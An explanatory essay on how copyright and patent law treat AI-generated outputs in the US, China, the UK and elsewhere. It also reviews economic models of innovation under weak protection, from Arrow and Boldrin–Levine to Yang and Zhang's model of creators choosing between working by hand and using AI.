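# Innovation when AI outputs can be freely copied: the evidence on weak intellectual property protection

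## What protection AI outputs have, and why copying matters to innovators

Intellectual property law lets the maker of a book, design or invention stop other people from copying it for a time. The usual economic argument for this right is that making something new costs a lot before the first sale, while copying it costs very little. If anyone may copy, rivals can push the price down to the cost of a copy before the creator has recovered the initial investment, and a creator who expects this may never start. In many countries, the text, images, code, designs and inventions that AI systems produce (AI outputs, for short) now get little or none of this protection. Economists can study whether people keep investing and inventing under these conditions, because some trades have long operated with free copying, and governments have strengthened and weakened these rights before.

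Suppose a novel costs a publisher $60,000 to commission, edit and typeset, and each printed copy then costs $4. At a price of $10, the publisher breaks even after selling 10,000 copies. A rival who only has to scan and print the book can charge $5 and still make money. If the publisher matches that price, it needs to sell 60,000 copies to break even, and if competition among copiers drives the price down to $4, it can never recover the $60,000. In general, a creator breaks even only if (p − c) × q is at least F, where p is the price, c is the cost per copy, q is the number of copies sold and F is the initial outlay. Free copying pushes p down toward c.

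The example assumes that the copier is fast and spends almost nothing, but copying is often slow and expensive. The money and time a rival must spend to produce a working copy is called the imitation cost, and the period when the creator can sell alone before copies arrive is called lead time. A higher imitation cost and a longer lead time both raise what economists call appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that its maker can keep. An exclusive right, such as a copyright or a patent, raises appropriability by law, but readers who would have paid $5 for the novel go without, and later authors need permission to build on it.

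### Four legal tools

Copyright covers expression, such as the particular words, lines of code or brushstrokes in a work, but not the ideas or facts behind it. It arises when someone creates the work and usually lasts for decades. A patent covers an invention, such as how a thing works or how to make it. The inventor has to apply for the patent and publish the details of the invention. In return, the inventor can stop others from using it, even if they later invent the same thing independently, generally for twenty years from the application.

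Trade secret law protects valuable information that a firm takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but not against a competitor who discovers the same thing independently. Contracts are the most flexible tool but have the narrowest reach, because they bind only the people who agree to them. An AI company can forbid its customers to train rival models on its system's answers, but that contract doesn't bind a stranger who finds the answers on a public website.

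Copyright and patents protect AI outputs less well than the other tools do, mainly because both require a human author or inventor. The result is thin protection, a legal position in which others may copy most or all of a work without permission.

### The United States

American copyright covers only what a human created. This human authorship requirement is older than AI, and courts had already refused copyright in messages that supposedly came from spirits and in photographs taken by a monkey. A case about a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" tested the requirement on AI. As Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a system, the Creativity Machine, that made the picture on its own. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Thaler sued the Office's head,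 Shira Perlmutter. A federal district court sided with the Office in 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025.

Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether copyright could cover an AI system's work without a direct, traditional contribution from a human author. The government's lawyers urged the justices not to take the case, while people on both sides of the debate wanted an answer, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). On 2 March 2026 the Court declined to hear the case, without comment. That leaves the appeal ruling in place but does not endorse it. The justices can still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI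 Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* was in one way an easy case, because Thaler had told the U.S. Copyright Office that no human took part. Most people who use these systems write a prompt, look at the result, and try again. The Office addressed such users in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025). It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make the user an author because they give the user too little control over the output. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright never protects, and the system determines how they are expressed. To show this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe. The picture had the cat and the pipe, but also a breed, a pose and a facial expression that nobody had specified, and a stray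 human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt, entered again, produced a very different cat.

In the US Copyright Office's view, putting more effort into prompts does not earn a user copyright in the output. American copyright has depended on originality, not labor, since a 1991 Supreme Court decision about telephone directories, and the Office compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again. It also rejected the idea that a user becomes the author by choosing one output from many.

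The Copyright Office distinguishes prompting an AI from taking a photograph or painting like Jackson Pollock, even though a camera makes the image mechanically and Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. The Supreme Court upheld copyright in photographs in 1884, but the Office noted that the photographer in that case had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and draperies, and that Pollock chose the colors and layers and moved his own arm. The Office admitted that the difference is one of degree. It allowed that future tools might give users enough control to count as authors, and added that more automation could weaken their claim to authorship. AI agents that plan, write and revise from a single instruction look like an example of such automation.

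A court may soon decide whether the Copyright Office has drawn this line in the right place. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won first prize in a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office refused to register the picture, and Allen sued. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen relies on the 1884 photography case, while the Office relies on its usual position that only human-authored expression qualifies for copyright. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

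For now, copyright can still protect quite a lot of work made with AI. It covers a person's own text, drawing or music where that is perceptible in the output. An artist who fed a pen drawing of a masked face with roses into an image generator got a registration for the drawing's visible lines, but not for the realistic skin and lighting that the system added. Copyright also covers a creative selection or arrangement of AI material. For a comic book with AI pictures, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted protection for the choice of images and their placement with the text on each page, but not for the individual pictures. Edits to AI material are protected if they are creative enough, and a film does not lose its copyright because AI generated some of its special effects.

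So a competitor may copy a single picture from that comic, but may not reprint the book. The competitor also has to guess which parts a human made, because the comic doesn't mark them. That uncertainty probably deters some copying that the law would allow.

Patent law takes a somewhat different approach. In November 2025 the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) replaced its 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI. Under the new guidance, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), only natural persons can be inventors, and the same test applies whether or not they used AI. To meet that test, called conception, a person must have had in mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, so that building it took only ordinary skill, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. The guidance puts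 AI systems in the same category as laboratory equipment, according to Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025).

The change's effect on someone who asks a model for a new compound and recognizes a good answer is less clear. Mondaq's legal commentary *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* suggests that picking out a valuable result, or writing an insightful prompt, may now be enough. If that reading is right, the same prompting and choosing could earn a patent but not a copyright. But this is a lawyer's forecast, and a court hearing a challenge to such a patent will apply the conception test for itself. An invention that no human conceived has no eligible inventor, and once someone publishes it, anyone may use it unless another patent prevents it.

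### China

Chinese courts also require human authorship, but some have found it in a user's prompts. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the claimant had made an image with Stable Diffusion and posted it online, and the defendant reposted it without permission. The Beijing Internet Court ruled for the claimant, finding that the selection of more than 150 prompts and the later adjustments reflected the claimant's "intellectual achievements" and personal expression. American officials, by contrast, likened the use of over 600 prompts to repeated rolls of the dice.

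A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, reached a similar result in 2025. The claimant had generated an image and then reworked it in editing software. Two businesses that used the image and an adaptation of it had to pay compensation, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Creative edits can be protected in the United States too, so this second case differs less from American practice than it seems to, though the American copyright would cover only the edits.

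Other Chinese claimants have lost, mostly for lack of proof. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, refused protection for Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the claimant had no records of the process showing that the pictures expressed original human choices. That year the Beijing Internet Court itself turned down a claimant who offered only a reconstruction made afterwards. Such rulings do not bind later Chinese courts, so a firm cannot be sure how its own case would go, but it can at least keep its prompts, drafts and settings as evidence. Protection in China seems to depend less on whether someone used AI than on whether they can document their own contribution.

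### The United Kingdom and other countries

Britain is unusual because its copyright statute has expressly protected works with no human author since 1988. Protection lasts fifty years, and section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act names as author of a computer-generated work the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. For a general-purpose AI system, the UK government thinks this will usually be the person who typed the prompt. The minister who introduced the rule wanted people to be able to invest in artificial intelligence "with confidence". The rule was therefore a rare attempt to apply the incentive argument directly to AI outputs, decades before they were common.

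The rule has been little used, and courts have hardly tested it. It covers only original works, but judges have since come to define originality as a human author's own creative choices, which makes it unclear what the rule protects. In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the section unless evidence of its value emerged. It reasoned that copyright exists to correct a market failure, and that there may be no failure to correct when a finished work costs almost nothing to produce. In the earlier example, a price close to c does no harm if F is close to zero.

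The public consultation behind this proposal produced little evidence either way. Of those who answered the survey questions on computer-generated works, 78% opposed keeping the protection, but many of them came from the creative industries and saw AI outputs as competition. About a third of respondents said how removal would affect their own organization, and 41% of those expected some harm. In their written comments, they mostly worried about legal confusion. Some respondents suggested a compromise of a much shorter right, lasting two to ten years, to match the small effort an AI output takes.

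Removing section 9(3) would leave some protection in place. British law separately protects sound recordings, films and broadcasts, whether or not anyone was creative in making them, so a recording of AI music would still be protected even if the tune itself was free to copy. In October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, complained in a letter to the responsible minister (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright. Section 9(3) therefore appears still to be law, though an investor would be unwise to count on it for fifty years.

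India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have rules like the British one, and these are also largely untested. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's Copyright Office has accepted that a work made by AI can have copyright. But the office rejected an application that named the AI system DABUS as the author, after the applicant had refused to name anyone else.

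Most other countries that have considered the question are closer to the American position. The member states of the European Union agreed in 2024 that purely AI-generated works get no copyright and that protection requires significant human input. South Korea's official guide limits protection to the parts that a person altered or added, or to a creative arrangement of the whole. Japan decides case by case. Its guidelines list the detail of the prompts and the number of attempts among the relevant factors, so a persistent user has a better chance of getting copyright there than in the United States.

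### Three things a rival can copy

People who argue about free copying of AI often confuse three things. One is the output a user obtains, such as a logo, a product description or a piece of software. A competitor who copies it saves the money and time the user spent on it, which may be a few cents and ten minutes, or weeks of directing and testing for a large program. Nearly all the law described so far concerns such outputs.

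The second is a model's outputs in bulk, used as training data. In a process called distillation, a rival can send a strong model many questions, collect the answers, and train its own model to respond in the same way. The rival wants the model's ability rather than any particular answer, so it never needs to publish the answers it collects.

The third object is the model itself, which consists of program code and weights, the numbers produced by training. Someone who has these files and enough computing power can run the system without training anything. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can rely on trade secret law and security measures. One that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives up secrecy and can rely only on the terms of its license. Copyright protects the human-written code, but its protection of the weights, which no person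 wrote, is much less certain. A few respondents asked the U.S. Copyright Office for a new right to cover the weights, but the Office saw no good case for any new right in AI-generated material.

The three should be kept apart because the fixed cost arises in different places. The British market-failure argument is convincing for a single AI picture, but it does not cover the model that generated it. The model's developer spent a great deal before anyone typed a prompt. That spending is the fixed cost, F, that someone has to recover, and thin protection for outputs can affect its recovery in two ways.

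### How thin protection reaches the developer

The first way is through customers, who may pay less for an AI tool if they cannot stop others from copying its results. A games studio that sells generated character art has reason to care about this, while a company that uses a model to draft internal memos has almost no reason to. A very small number of respondents to the British consultation said that AI systems might lose some appeal if users could not protect what they created. OpenAI told the UK government that removing the British rule would not affect the company, because it claims no copyright in outputs, but we can infer little from this about what its customers would pay for.

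Customers can also adapt to weak copyright protection. By July 2026, companies that let AI write much of their software were documenting what their engineers contributed, keeping people involved in the most valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. These measures cost money, so they should slightly reduce what companies will pay for AI coding tools. They also suggest that companies would rather work around the weak protection than give up the tools.

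Two pieces of evidence bear on whether this loss of demand is big enough to discourage developers, and neither is strong. The British government observed that the United States and China, which have no special rule for computer-generated works, attract more AI investment than Britain, which has one. But those countries also differ from Britain in market size, capital and much else, and Chinese courts have protected some outputs anyway. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed to the rapid growth of AI as a sign that existing incentives suffice. These include patents, copyright and trade secrets in the systems themselves, outside funding and the advantage of being first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, told the Office that hardly any AI innovation came from a hope of copyright in outputs. But much of that growth came before it was settled whether outputs could be protected,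 so some early customers may have expected rights that they turned out not to have. The evidence does rule out the claim that developers will not invest at all without copyright in outputs.

The second way involves rivals. If a competitor can learn from a model's answers, the imitation cost of the model falls, and the developer faces the novelist's problem on a much larger scale: somebody else sells a similar service without having paid the whole of F. Stronger copyright in outputs would help the developer less than one might expect. Under the British rule, the author is usually whoever typed the prompt, so a rival that queries a model a million times would tend to own the million answers, and the developer could rely only on its contract. A rival would run into somebody else's copyright only if it gathered answers that other users had published. The right to enforce that copyright would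 belong to those users, and courts are still deciding whether training on protected works needs permission.

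## Economic theory: when innovation pays without exclusive rights

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the standard account of the trade-off between the incentive to create and access to what is created. He treated an invention as information. Passing information to one more user costs very little, so the ideal price is close to zero. At that price, the inventor earns almost nothing from selling the invention, like a publisher whose novel anyone may copy.

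Arrow saw little hope of selling information without an exclusive right, because the first buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. A careful buyer also wants to see the information before paying, and then has it for free. The inventor could keep it secret and use it alone, but other people might make much better use of it. Research is also risky, and full insurance against failure would weaken the inventor's incentive to succeed. Arrow therefore expected competitive markets to spend too little on invention. Patents would only partly correct this, because products reveal something of how they work and employees take what they know to new jobs.

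Nordhaus's *The Optimal Life of a Patent* describes three possible results of cheap copying. Firms may not produce the information at all, they may keep it secret, or competition may become imperfect. All three are inefficient, which is an argument for patents but doesn't settle how long they should last. In Nordhaus's model, as Scherer (2015) explains it in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, a longer patent leads firms to do more research into cheaper production but delays the competition that passes the savings on to buyers. The best length balances these two effects.

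Brent Lutes, chief economist of the U.S. Copyright Office, points out in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (2025) that high prices for old works raise the cost of making new ones, so an exclusive right can encourage one innovator but hinder later ones.

### The break-even condition

Nordhaus assumed that only the patent holds copiers back. Scherer counts this among the model's main limitations, because copiers need time to notice that a product is worth copying and more time to develop their own version. Without any exclusive right, a project still pays if

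m × L + A ≥ F

where m is what the product earns each month before copies arrive, after production costs, L is the lead time in months, A is everything it earns after copies arrive, and F is the cost of creating it.

Suppose a product costs $60 million to create, earns $10 million a month until someone copies it, and earns nothing after that. The firm needs a lead time of at least six months to recover its cost. With a lead time of 12 months, the product brings in $120 million, so the firm makes it. If the lead time shrinks to 3 months, revenue falls to $30 million, and the firm makes the product only if the cost of creating it also falls below $30 million.

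A technology that speeds up copying often lowers the cost of creation too, so innovation can rise or fall. If a product earns $10 million a month until it is copied, and a new tool cuts the lead time from 12 months to 3 and the creation cost from $60 million to $20 million, the firm's profit falls from $60 million to $10 million, but the firm still makes the product. If the tool cuts the lead time to one month, the product earns only $10 million and the firm drops it. The same tool can also make unprofitable products profitable. A smaller product that earns $1 million a month and costs $15 million to create loses money with a 12-month lead, but makes money with a 3-month lead if its creation cost falls to $2 million.

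*Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024) describes how file sharing cut the recorded music industry's revenue while software and online distribution cut its costs. Bringing an album to market had traditionally cost about a million dollars, and artists could now do it for very little. The number of new songs rose sharply, as did the number of new books, films and television programs. *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (Boldrin and Levine, 2005) cites early estimates that piracy had reduced music revenue by less than 20%, while the cost of a sound studio fell from $50,000 to $1,000 between 1992 and 2002. But copyright stayed in force throughout and many listeners went on paying, so this is evidence about weaker protection rather than no protection. We also can't tell from the number of new songs whether the expensive kinds of recording survived.

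Which part of F gets cheaper also matters. Cuntz, Fink and Stamm (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, point out that even if invention were free, turning an invention into a finished product would still cost money. A drug company that got its compounds for nothing would still have to pay for years of clinical trials, and a copier could still take advantage of that spending.

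Risk makes the condition harder to meet. If the $60 million product has only a one-in-three chance of selling at all, a 12-month lead gives expected earnings of $40 million, and the firm should not go ahead. The innovator has to cover the cost of its failures with earnings from its successes, while copiers can wait and imitate only the products that succeed.

The term A makes the condition easier to meet, and it is often larger than zero. According to Scherer, customers may trust the first brand and pay more for it, and the first producer may have learned to make the product more cheaply, kept some production methods secret, or built up a sales network. If the firm in the example could still earn $1 million a month for 30 months after copies arrived, a 3-month lead would be just enough.

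### Selling the first copy

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that innovation can pay even if every buyer immediately becomes a competitor. In their model, the innovator pays a cost, C, to create the first copy. From the first sale onward, anyone who owns a copy can make and sell more, with no patent, copyright or license to stop them. But copying takes time, so at first there is only one copy.

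Whoever buys that copy also gets the copies made from it, the copies made from those, and so on. Competing buyers should therefore bid its price up to the value of the whole stream. If each copy turns into β copies every period, the price of the first one is

q₀ = u′(1) + βδ × u′(β) + (βδ)² × u′(β²) + …

Here u′(k) is what people will pay to use one copy for one period when k copies exist, and δ is a discount for waiting. The innovator goes ahead if q₀ is at least C. Nobody has a monopoly in this model. The first copy is valuable because it is scarce, like land in a city center.

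Suppose the only copy of a song rents for $1,000 in its first month, and each copy becomes four every month after that. If the larger supply halves the price each month, the second month brings in 4 × $500, or $2,000, and revenue keeps doubling. Economists call such demand elastic, meaning that a lower price raises total revenue. If demand is inelastic and the price instead drops to $62.50 in the second month, that month brings in only $250. At the same rate of decline, the third brings in about $63, and all the rent together is worth at most about $1,333. Faster copying raises the value of the first copy in the elastic case and lowers it in the inelastic case, but never below $1,000, because there is only one copy during the first month.

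Boldrin and Levine's best modern illustration is the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had no copyright because it was a US government document, and the government put it online for free on the day of publication, 22 July 2004. W.W. Norton had agreed to sell a paperback from the same day. A rival edition from St. Martin's, with added articles by *New York Times* reporters, came out about two weeks later. Norton still sold about 1.1 million copies, most of them apparently before the rival arrived, and Boldrin and Levine estimate that it made at least $1 million. But taxpayers had already paid for the investigation and the writing, so Norton's lead time only had to cover a rush printing job, a much smaller F than the cost of producing the report.

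The theory's main difficulty is instant copying. Clement (2002), in *Was Napster Right?*, reports that the Nobel laureate and growth economist Robert Solow liked Boldrin and Levine's paper but asked what would happen if copying followed invention more quickly. In the example, a song that earns $1,000 as the only copy for a month earns about $1.40 as the only copy for an hour. Quah (2002), in *24/7 competitive innovation*, found that competitive markets fail, as the traditional view holds, if the model lets people act faster and faster as technology advances. Two other changes to the model made competition efficient again. One of them weakened property rights further by letting consumers as well as owners make and sell copies. The result therefore depends a good deal on how one models copying. Boldrin and Levine accept in the 2005 version of their paper that the first-period price falls to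 zero as the periods get shorter.

Boldrin and Levine fall back on the assumption that demand is elastic, which would keep revenue high however fast copies multiply. Benjamin Klein, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called this assumption arbitrary and asked why record companies did not then price their CDs as low as possible. Boldrin and Levine answered that copies cost something to make and that producers have limited capacity. This answer works better for CDs than for digital files, which almost anyone can copy. Only so many people want a given song, and Boldrin and Levine themselves note that demand must become inelastic as the price approaches zero. For digital files, Klein's objection seems stronger.

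Paul Romer, who developed the leading theory of growth through new ideas, objected that the inventor's right to the first sale would be "an empty promise". He argued that no one would pay millions for the first few pills of a drug, because a generic manufacturer could buy one pill, analyze it and start production. Boldrin and Levine reply that copying a drug takes time. India stopped recognizing product patents on drugs in 1972, yet generic versions typically appeared there about five years after a drug's launch elsewhere. Copiers waited about a year to see whether the drug sold, then spent three or four years on imitation and regulatory approval.

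From this they estimate what drug companies would lose without patents. They assume that the original maker would sell alone for five years instead of ten, then keep half the market at the same price, and that the interest rate is 6%. They put the loss at about 25% of present value, but the same assumptions actually give about 13%. If the company earned nothing after copies arrived, the loss would be about 43%, so the estimate depends heavily on A. The five-year lead may come mostly from regulators rather than from the difficulty of copying, and faster approval of generics would shorten it.

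Large creation costs are the other difficulty. Half an airliner design is of little use, so someone has to raise all of C before there is anything to sell, and q₀ may be too small to cover it. Boldrin and Levine admitted that competition would then leave some worthwhile innovations unmade. They suggested that innovators could raise the money through lotteries or contracts that pay out only if the project succeeds, but Quah doubted that these would solve the problem. Robert Lucas, another Nobel laureate, thought the theory was correct but questioned where it applies. He accepted it for music but doubted it for drugs, which cost millions to develop.

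Boldrin and Levine's better answer to instant copying is to earn money from something else. A complementary asset is something an innovator needs to profit from an innovation and that others cannot easily copy, such as a brand, a customer base or expertise. In 2002 the software company Red Hat sold its version of the free Linux operating system for $59.95, while two other companies legally sold identical copies for about $16. Red Hat sold far more but found that it was still not selling enough. By 2005 it gave one version away and charged businesses $349 to $2,499 a year for another, which included support from its own engineers. Copying did not destroy that income, because free copies create more users who need help. The method works only if the innovator owns the complementary asset, and a rival with better engineers could have taken Red Hat's business.

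### When copiers become innovators

Arrow gave the example of a researcher who discovers that a certain metal resists heat, which prompts someone else to test related metals. No workable patent law could make everyone pay for using a discovery in this way, and Arrow saw this as another reason to expect too little invention. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) shows that such unpaid use can also be a reason to expect more invention. The paper studies follow-on innovation, which builds on earlier work, as Microsoft's Excel built on the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, which had built on VisiCalc.

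In James Bessen and Eric Maskin's model, two firms can each try to make an invention. They take different approaches, so the chance that at least one succeeds is higher if both try. Without patents, each firm can freely imitate the other's success, and competition leaves each with a share, s, of the invention's value. That share is at most one half, and it is smaller if competition lowers the total they earn.

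Imitation hurts the innovator if there is only one invention to make. Suppose the invention is worth $100 million, one firm alone succeeds half the time, and at least one of two firms succeeds three-quarters of the time. Leaving research costs aside, a firm with no rival expects $50 million. A firm with a rival that imitates it expects at most half of $75 million, or $37.5 million. The rival may prefer to skip the research and wait to copy. For such isolated inventions, Bessen and Maskin agree with the traditional case for patents, although patents can also draw too many firms into pursuing the same invention.

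The calculation changes if each success makes another invention possible. Suppose every invention in the series is worth $100 million, and the series ends when nobody manages the next step. A firm working alone can expect one invention on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on), worth $100 million. Two firms can expect three, worth $300 million. If they split this equally, each gets $150 million, so the original innovator is better off with an imitator. It gains as long as competition leaves each firm more than a third of the $300 million.

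The innovator gains from being imitated only if the imitator brings enough new ideas. If the two firms have such similar ideas that their joint chance of success is only 60%, they can expect 1.5 inventions between them. The innovator's half is worth $75 million, less than it would make alone. With an equal split, Bessen and Maskin's general condition is that p₂ exceeds 2p₁ / (1 + p₁), where p₁ is one firm's chance of success and p₂ is the chance that at least one of two firms succeeds. Firms whose chances are independent always meet this condition.

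A patent holder could license a rival and share the gains, but Bessen and Maskin argue that this can fail because the holder does not know the rival's costs. Suppose nine out of ten rivals could do the next piece of research for almost nothing, while the tenth would have to spend $10 million. For the tenth rival to accept a license, the holder must lower the fee by $10 million for all of them, because every rival will claim to have high costs. The holder may earn more by keeping the fee high and losing the tenth rival's research. In the model, patents then lower both total innovation and social welfare on average. But this happens only if high-cost rivals are fairly rare, which also limits how often a patent blocks research. If nearly all rivals have high costs, the holder sets a low fee, licensing works well, and patents are better for society than no patents.

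The result needs several other assumptions. Entering the market must cost something or take time, because otherwise imitators would enter after every discovery and drive the innovator's revenue to zero. The innovator must be unable to make all the follow-on inventions itself, and a patent must be broad enough to block the next invention in the series. Very valuable inventions must not be too rare compared with modest ones. The claim about the innovator's own profit also requires s to be close to one half, whereas society can gain even if competition destroys much of the firms' profit.

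In Bessen and Maskin's model, imitators sell products that differ from the original. They think good policy would limit "knockoff" copies while leaving room for developers who make similar products with new contributions. They suggest that software copyright, which leaves rivals free to use the same ideas, may have come closer to this than software patents did.

Firms sometimes seem to welcome imitation. When IBM launched its first personal computer in 1981, Apple, then the industry's leader, ran full-page newspaper advertisements that read "Welcome, IBM. Seriously." An advertisement is weak evidence of what Apple wanted, though. The model also predicts that such a welcome may not last. Both firms may prefer a world without patents before anyone has invented anything, but a firm that has won a patent will want to keep it, even if the patent slows the whole industry. The two firms could agree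 in advance to license their patents to each other, but only if they knew of each other before the industry existed.

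## Economic models of protection for AI outputs

Arrow, Boldrin and Levine, and Bessen and Maskin all wrote before AI could generate a finished picture from a written prompt. In their theories, the law treats every new work the same way. Under the human authorship requirement, copyright depends on how a picture was made, so one picture may be protected while a similar one is not, and people can choose which kind to make. Economists have only begun to model that choice. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) describe the theory on generative AI and intellectual property as still limited and name two early contributions.

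*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) examines both how much protection AI outputs should get and how much AI companies should pay for the human work they train on. Lawyers usually treat these as separate questions. In the December 2025 version of the model, a regulator sets both the protection and the payment at the start, and an AI company and a large number of creators then respond over two periods.

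### The creator's choice

Each creator can make one work per period, by hand or with AI, or make nothing. A work is either good, in which case it is worth 1 to consumers, or worthless. Creators' skill, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equals the chance that something they make by hand turns out good. The maker of a good human work keeps a share β of its value, and consumers get the rest. (In Boldrin and Levine's formula, β stood for the speed of copying.) Working by hand costs cH, so on average it pays

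βx − cH

With AI, the chance of a good work also depends on the quality of the model, X, which lies between 0 and 1 too. The degree of automation, λ, is the weight on the model, so the chance is λX + (1 − λ)x. The maker keeps only φβ of a good work's value, where φ is the AI-copyrightability, the protection that AI outputs get relative to human works. Using AI therefore pays

φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − cA − p

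Here cA is the creator's own cost, which is lower than cH, and p is the price of using the model. A creator who makes nothing earns zero. If φ is 1, the law treats AI outputs like human works. Yang and Zhang keep φ above zero because people can earn something even from an unprotected work, for example by selling it directly to a publisher.

An extra unit of skill adds β to the payoff from working by hand but only φβ(1 − λ) to the payoff from using AI. The most skilled people therefore have the most reason to work by hand. Setting the two payoffs equal and solving for x gives the skill at which they start to do so:

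upper threshold = (λφβX + cH − cA − p) / (β[1 − (1 − λ)φ])

People below this level prefer AI, as long as it pays more than nothing. Setting the AI payoff to zero gives the skill at which it starts to pay:

lower threshold = (cA + p − λφβX) / ((1 − λ)φβ)

Everyone makes something if the lower threshold is below 0, and nobody works by hand if the upper threshold is above 1. If the lower threshold is above the upper one, nobody uses AI, and people whose skill exceeds cH/β work by hand.

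### A worked example

Yang and Zhang use the values cH = 0.3, cA = 0.05, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.6 for their charts. Suppose also that the AI model's quality is 0.4, that using it is free, and that the AI company pays nothing for training data. The table shows what happens at three levels of protection. Yang and Zhang do not report these figures, which are calculated from their economic model.

| Protection, φ | Make nothing | Use AI | Work by hand | Good works per creator | Creators' net income | Consumers' gain |
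|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | everyone | nobody | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | nobody | skill below 0.67 | skill above 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | skill below 0.44 | skill 0.44 to 0.51 | skill above 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Output is highest at the middle level of protection, φ = 0.5. With full protection, even very skilled people switch to AI. Someone with a skill of 0.9 makes a good work 90% of the time by hand and only 60% of the time with this AI model, but AI saves enough effort to raise their payoff from 0.24 to 0.31. At φ = 0.5, their payoff from using AI is only 0.13, so they go back to working by hand.

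When protection (φ) is 0.2, people at the low end of the skill range produce nothing. Someone with a skill of 0.2 has a 32% chance of making a good work with AI. That chance is worth about 0.10 at φ = 0.5, twice the cost of trying, but less than 0.04 at φ = 0.2, which is below the cost. Output in the example peaks at a φ of about 0.35, the lowest level at which the least skilled produce anything. Below about 0.19, nobody uses AI.

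More output does not always increase the net benefit, though. The total benefit to creators and consumers, minus the cost of making the works, is about 0.39 both at full protection and at φ = 0.5. Protection also affects output much less when the AI model is good. With a quality of 0.9 instead of 0.4, output is 0.74, 0.74 and 0.71 at the three levels of protection.

It is also unclear which row describes a country with thin protection, because the law only partly determines φ. Lead time and complementary assets can let people keep much of a work's value without any exclusive right, so removing copyright might lower φ only a little. A study of freelance art prices that Yang and Zhang cite suggests that some sellers do lose value, but φ probably varies by trade.

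### The AI company's choice

In the first period, the company offers its existing model. It has no costs at that point, and competition drives the model's price to zero. Before the second period, the company can improve the model by buying training data, at a fee f for each good human work. Each improvement takes more data than the last. The company then sets a price, and creators, who are now more numerous, choose again.

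Yang and Zhang assume that competition forces the company to offer users the best deal it can without losing money. An extra unit of model quality is worth φβλ to a user, which in the example is 0.36 at full protection and about 0.07 at φ = 0.2. Weak protection therefore reduces what users will pay for a better model, which is the loss of demand that some respondents to the British consultation warned about.

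The effect of this loss on the company's AI model depends on where the training data comes from. Yang and Zhang think that video generators still have plenty of older material to learn from. If such data is abundant and free, the company uses all of it and the AI model becomes as good as it can get, whatever the value of φ. Stronger protection then raises creators' income but doesn't improve the AI model. If the company has to pay for the data, stronger protection does improve the AI model, because users will pay more towards the cost. The presiding judge in one of the Chinese cases argued in an interview that copyright in AI outputs would encourage AI use and so drive investment. With abundant data, Yang and Zhang's economic model supports that argument only if training data costs money.

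Yang and Zhang prove that when training data is abundant, making it free gives the best model, the highest creator income and the highest social welfare in the second period. In their numerical examples, consumers also do best. Strong protection for outputs partly makes up for expensive data. If the first model is already good, free training data with full protection for AI outputs maximizes creators' income and social welfare over both periods. Consumers may still prefer weaker protection, because it leaves them a larger share of each work's value.

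### When human data run short

The results change if the company has already used up the older material, as Yang and Zhang think is roughly the case for language models. In the extreme case, the company can improve its model only with good human works from the first period. Strong protection for AI outputs then draws people away from working by hand, which leaves the company with less to train on.

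The figures below illustrate how large this effect can be. They give the quality of the second model when the market doubles in size, using a training formula that Yang and Zhang use for their charts. Like the earlier figures, they are calculated from the economic model.

| Protection, φ | Training data free | Fee of 0.2 per good work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

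With full protection and free data, everyone uses AI in the first period, so there is no new human work and the model stays at 0.40. At φ = 0.2, more than half of creators don't use AI, but nearly half work by hand, and the company can learn from everything good they make. Output per creator in the second period is then 0.71, compared with 0.44 under full protection. Yang and Zhang prove more generally that if human data is scarce and free, stronger protection for AI outputs leads to more AI works and higher creator income at first, but a worse model later.

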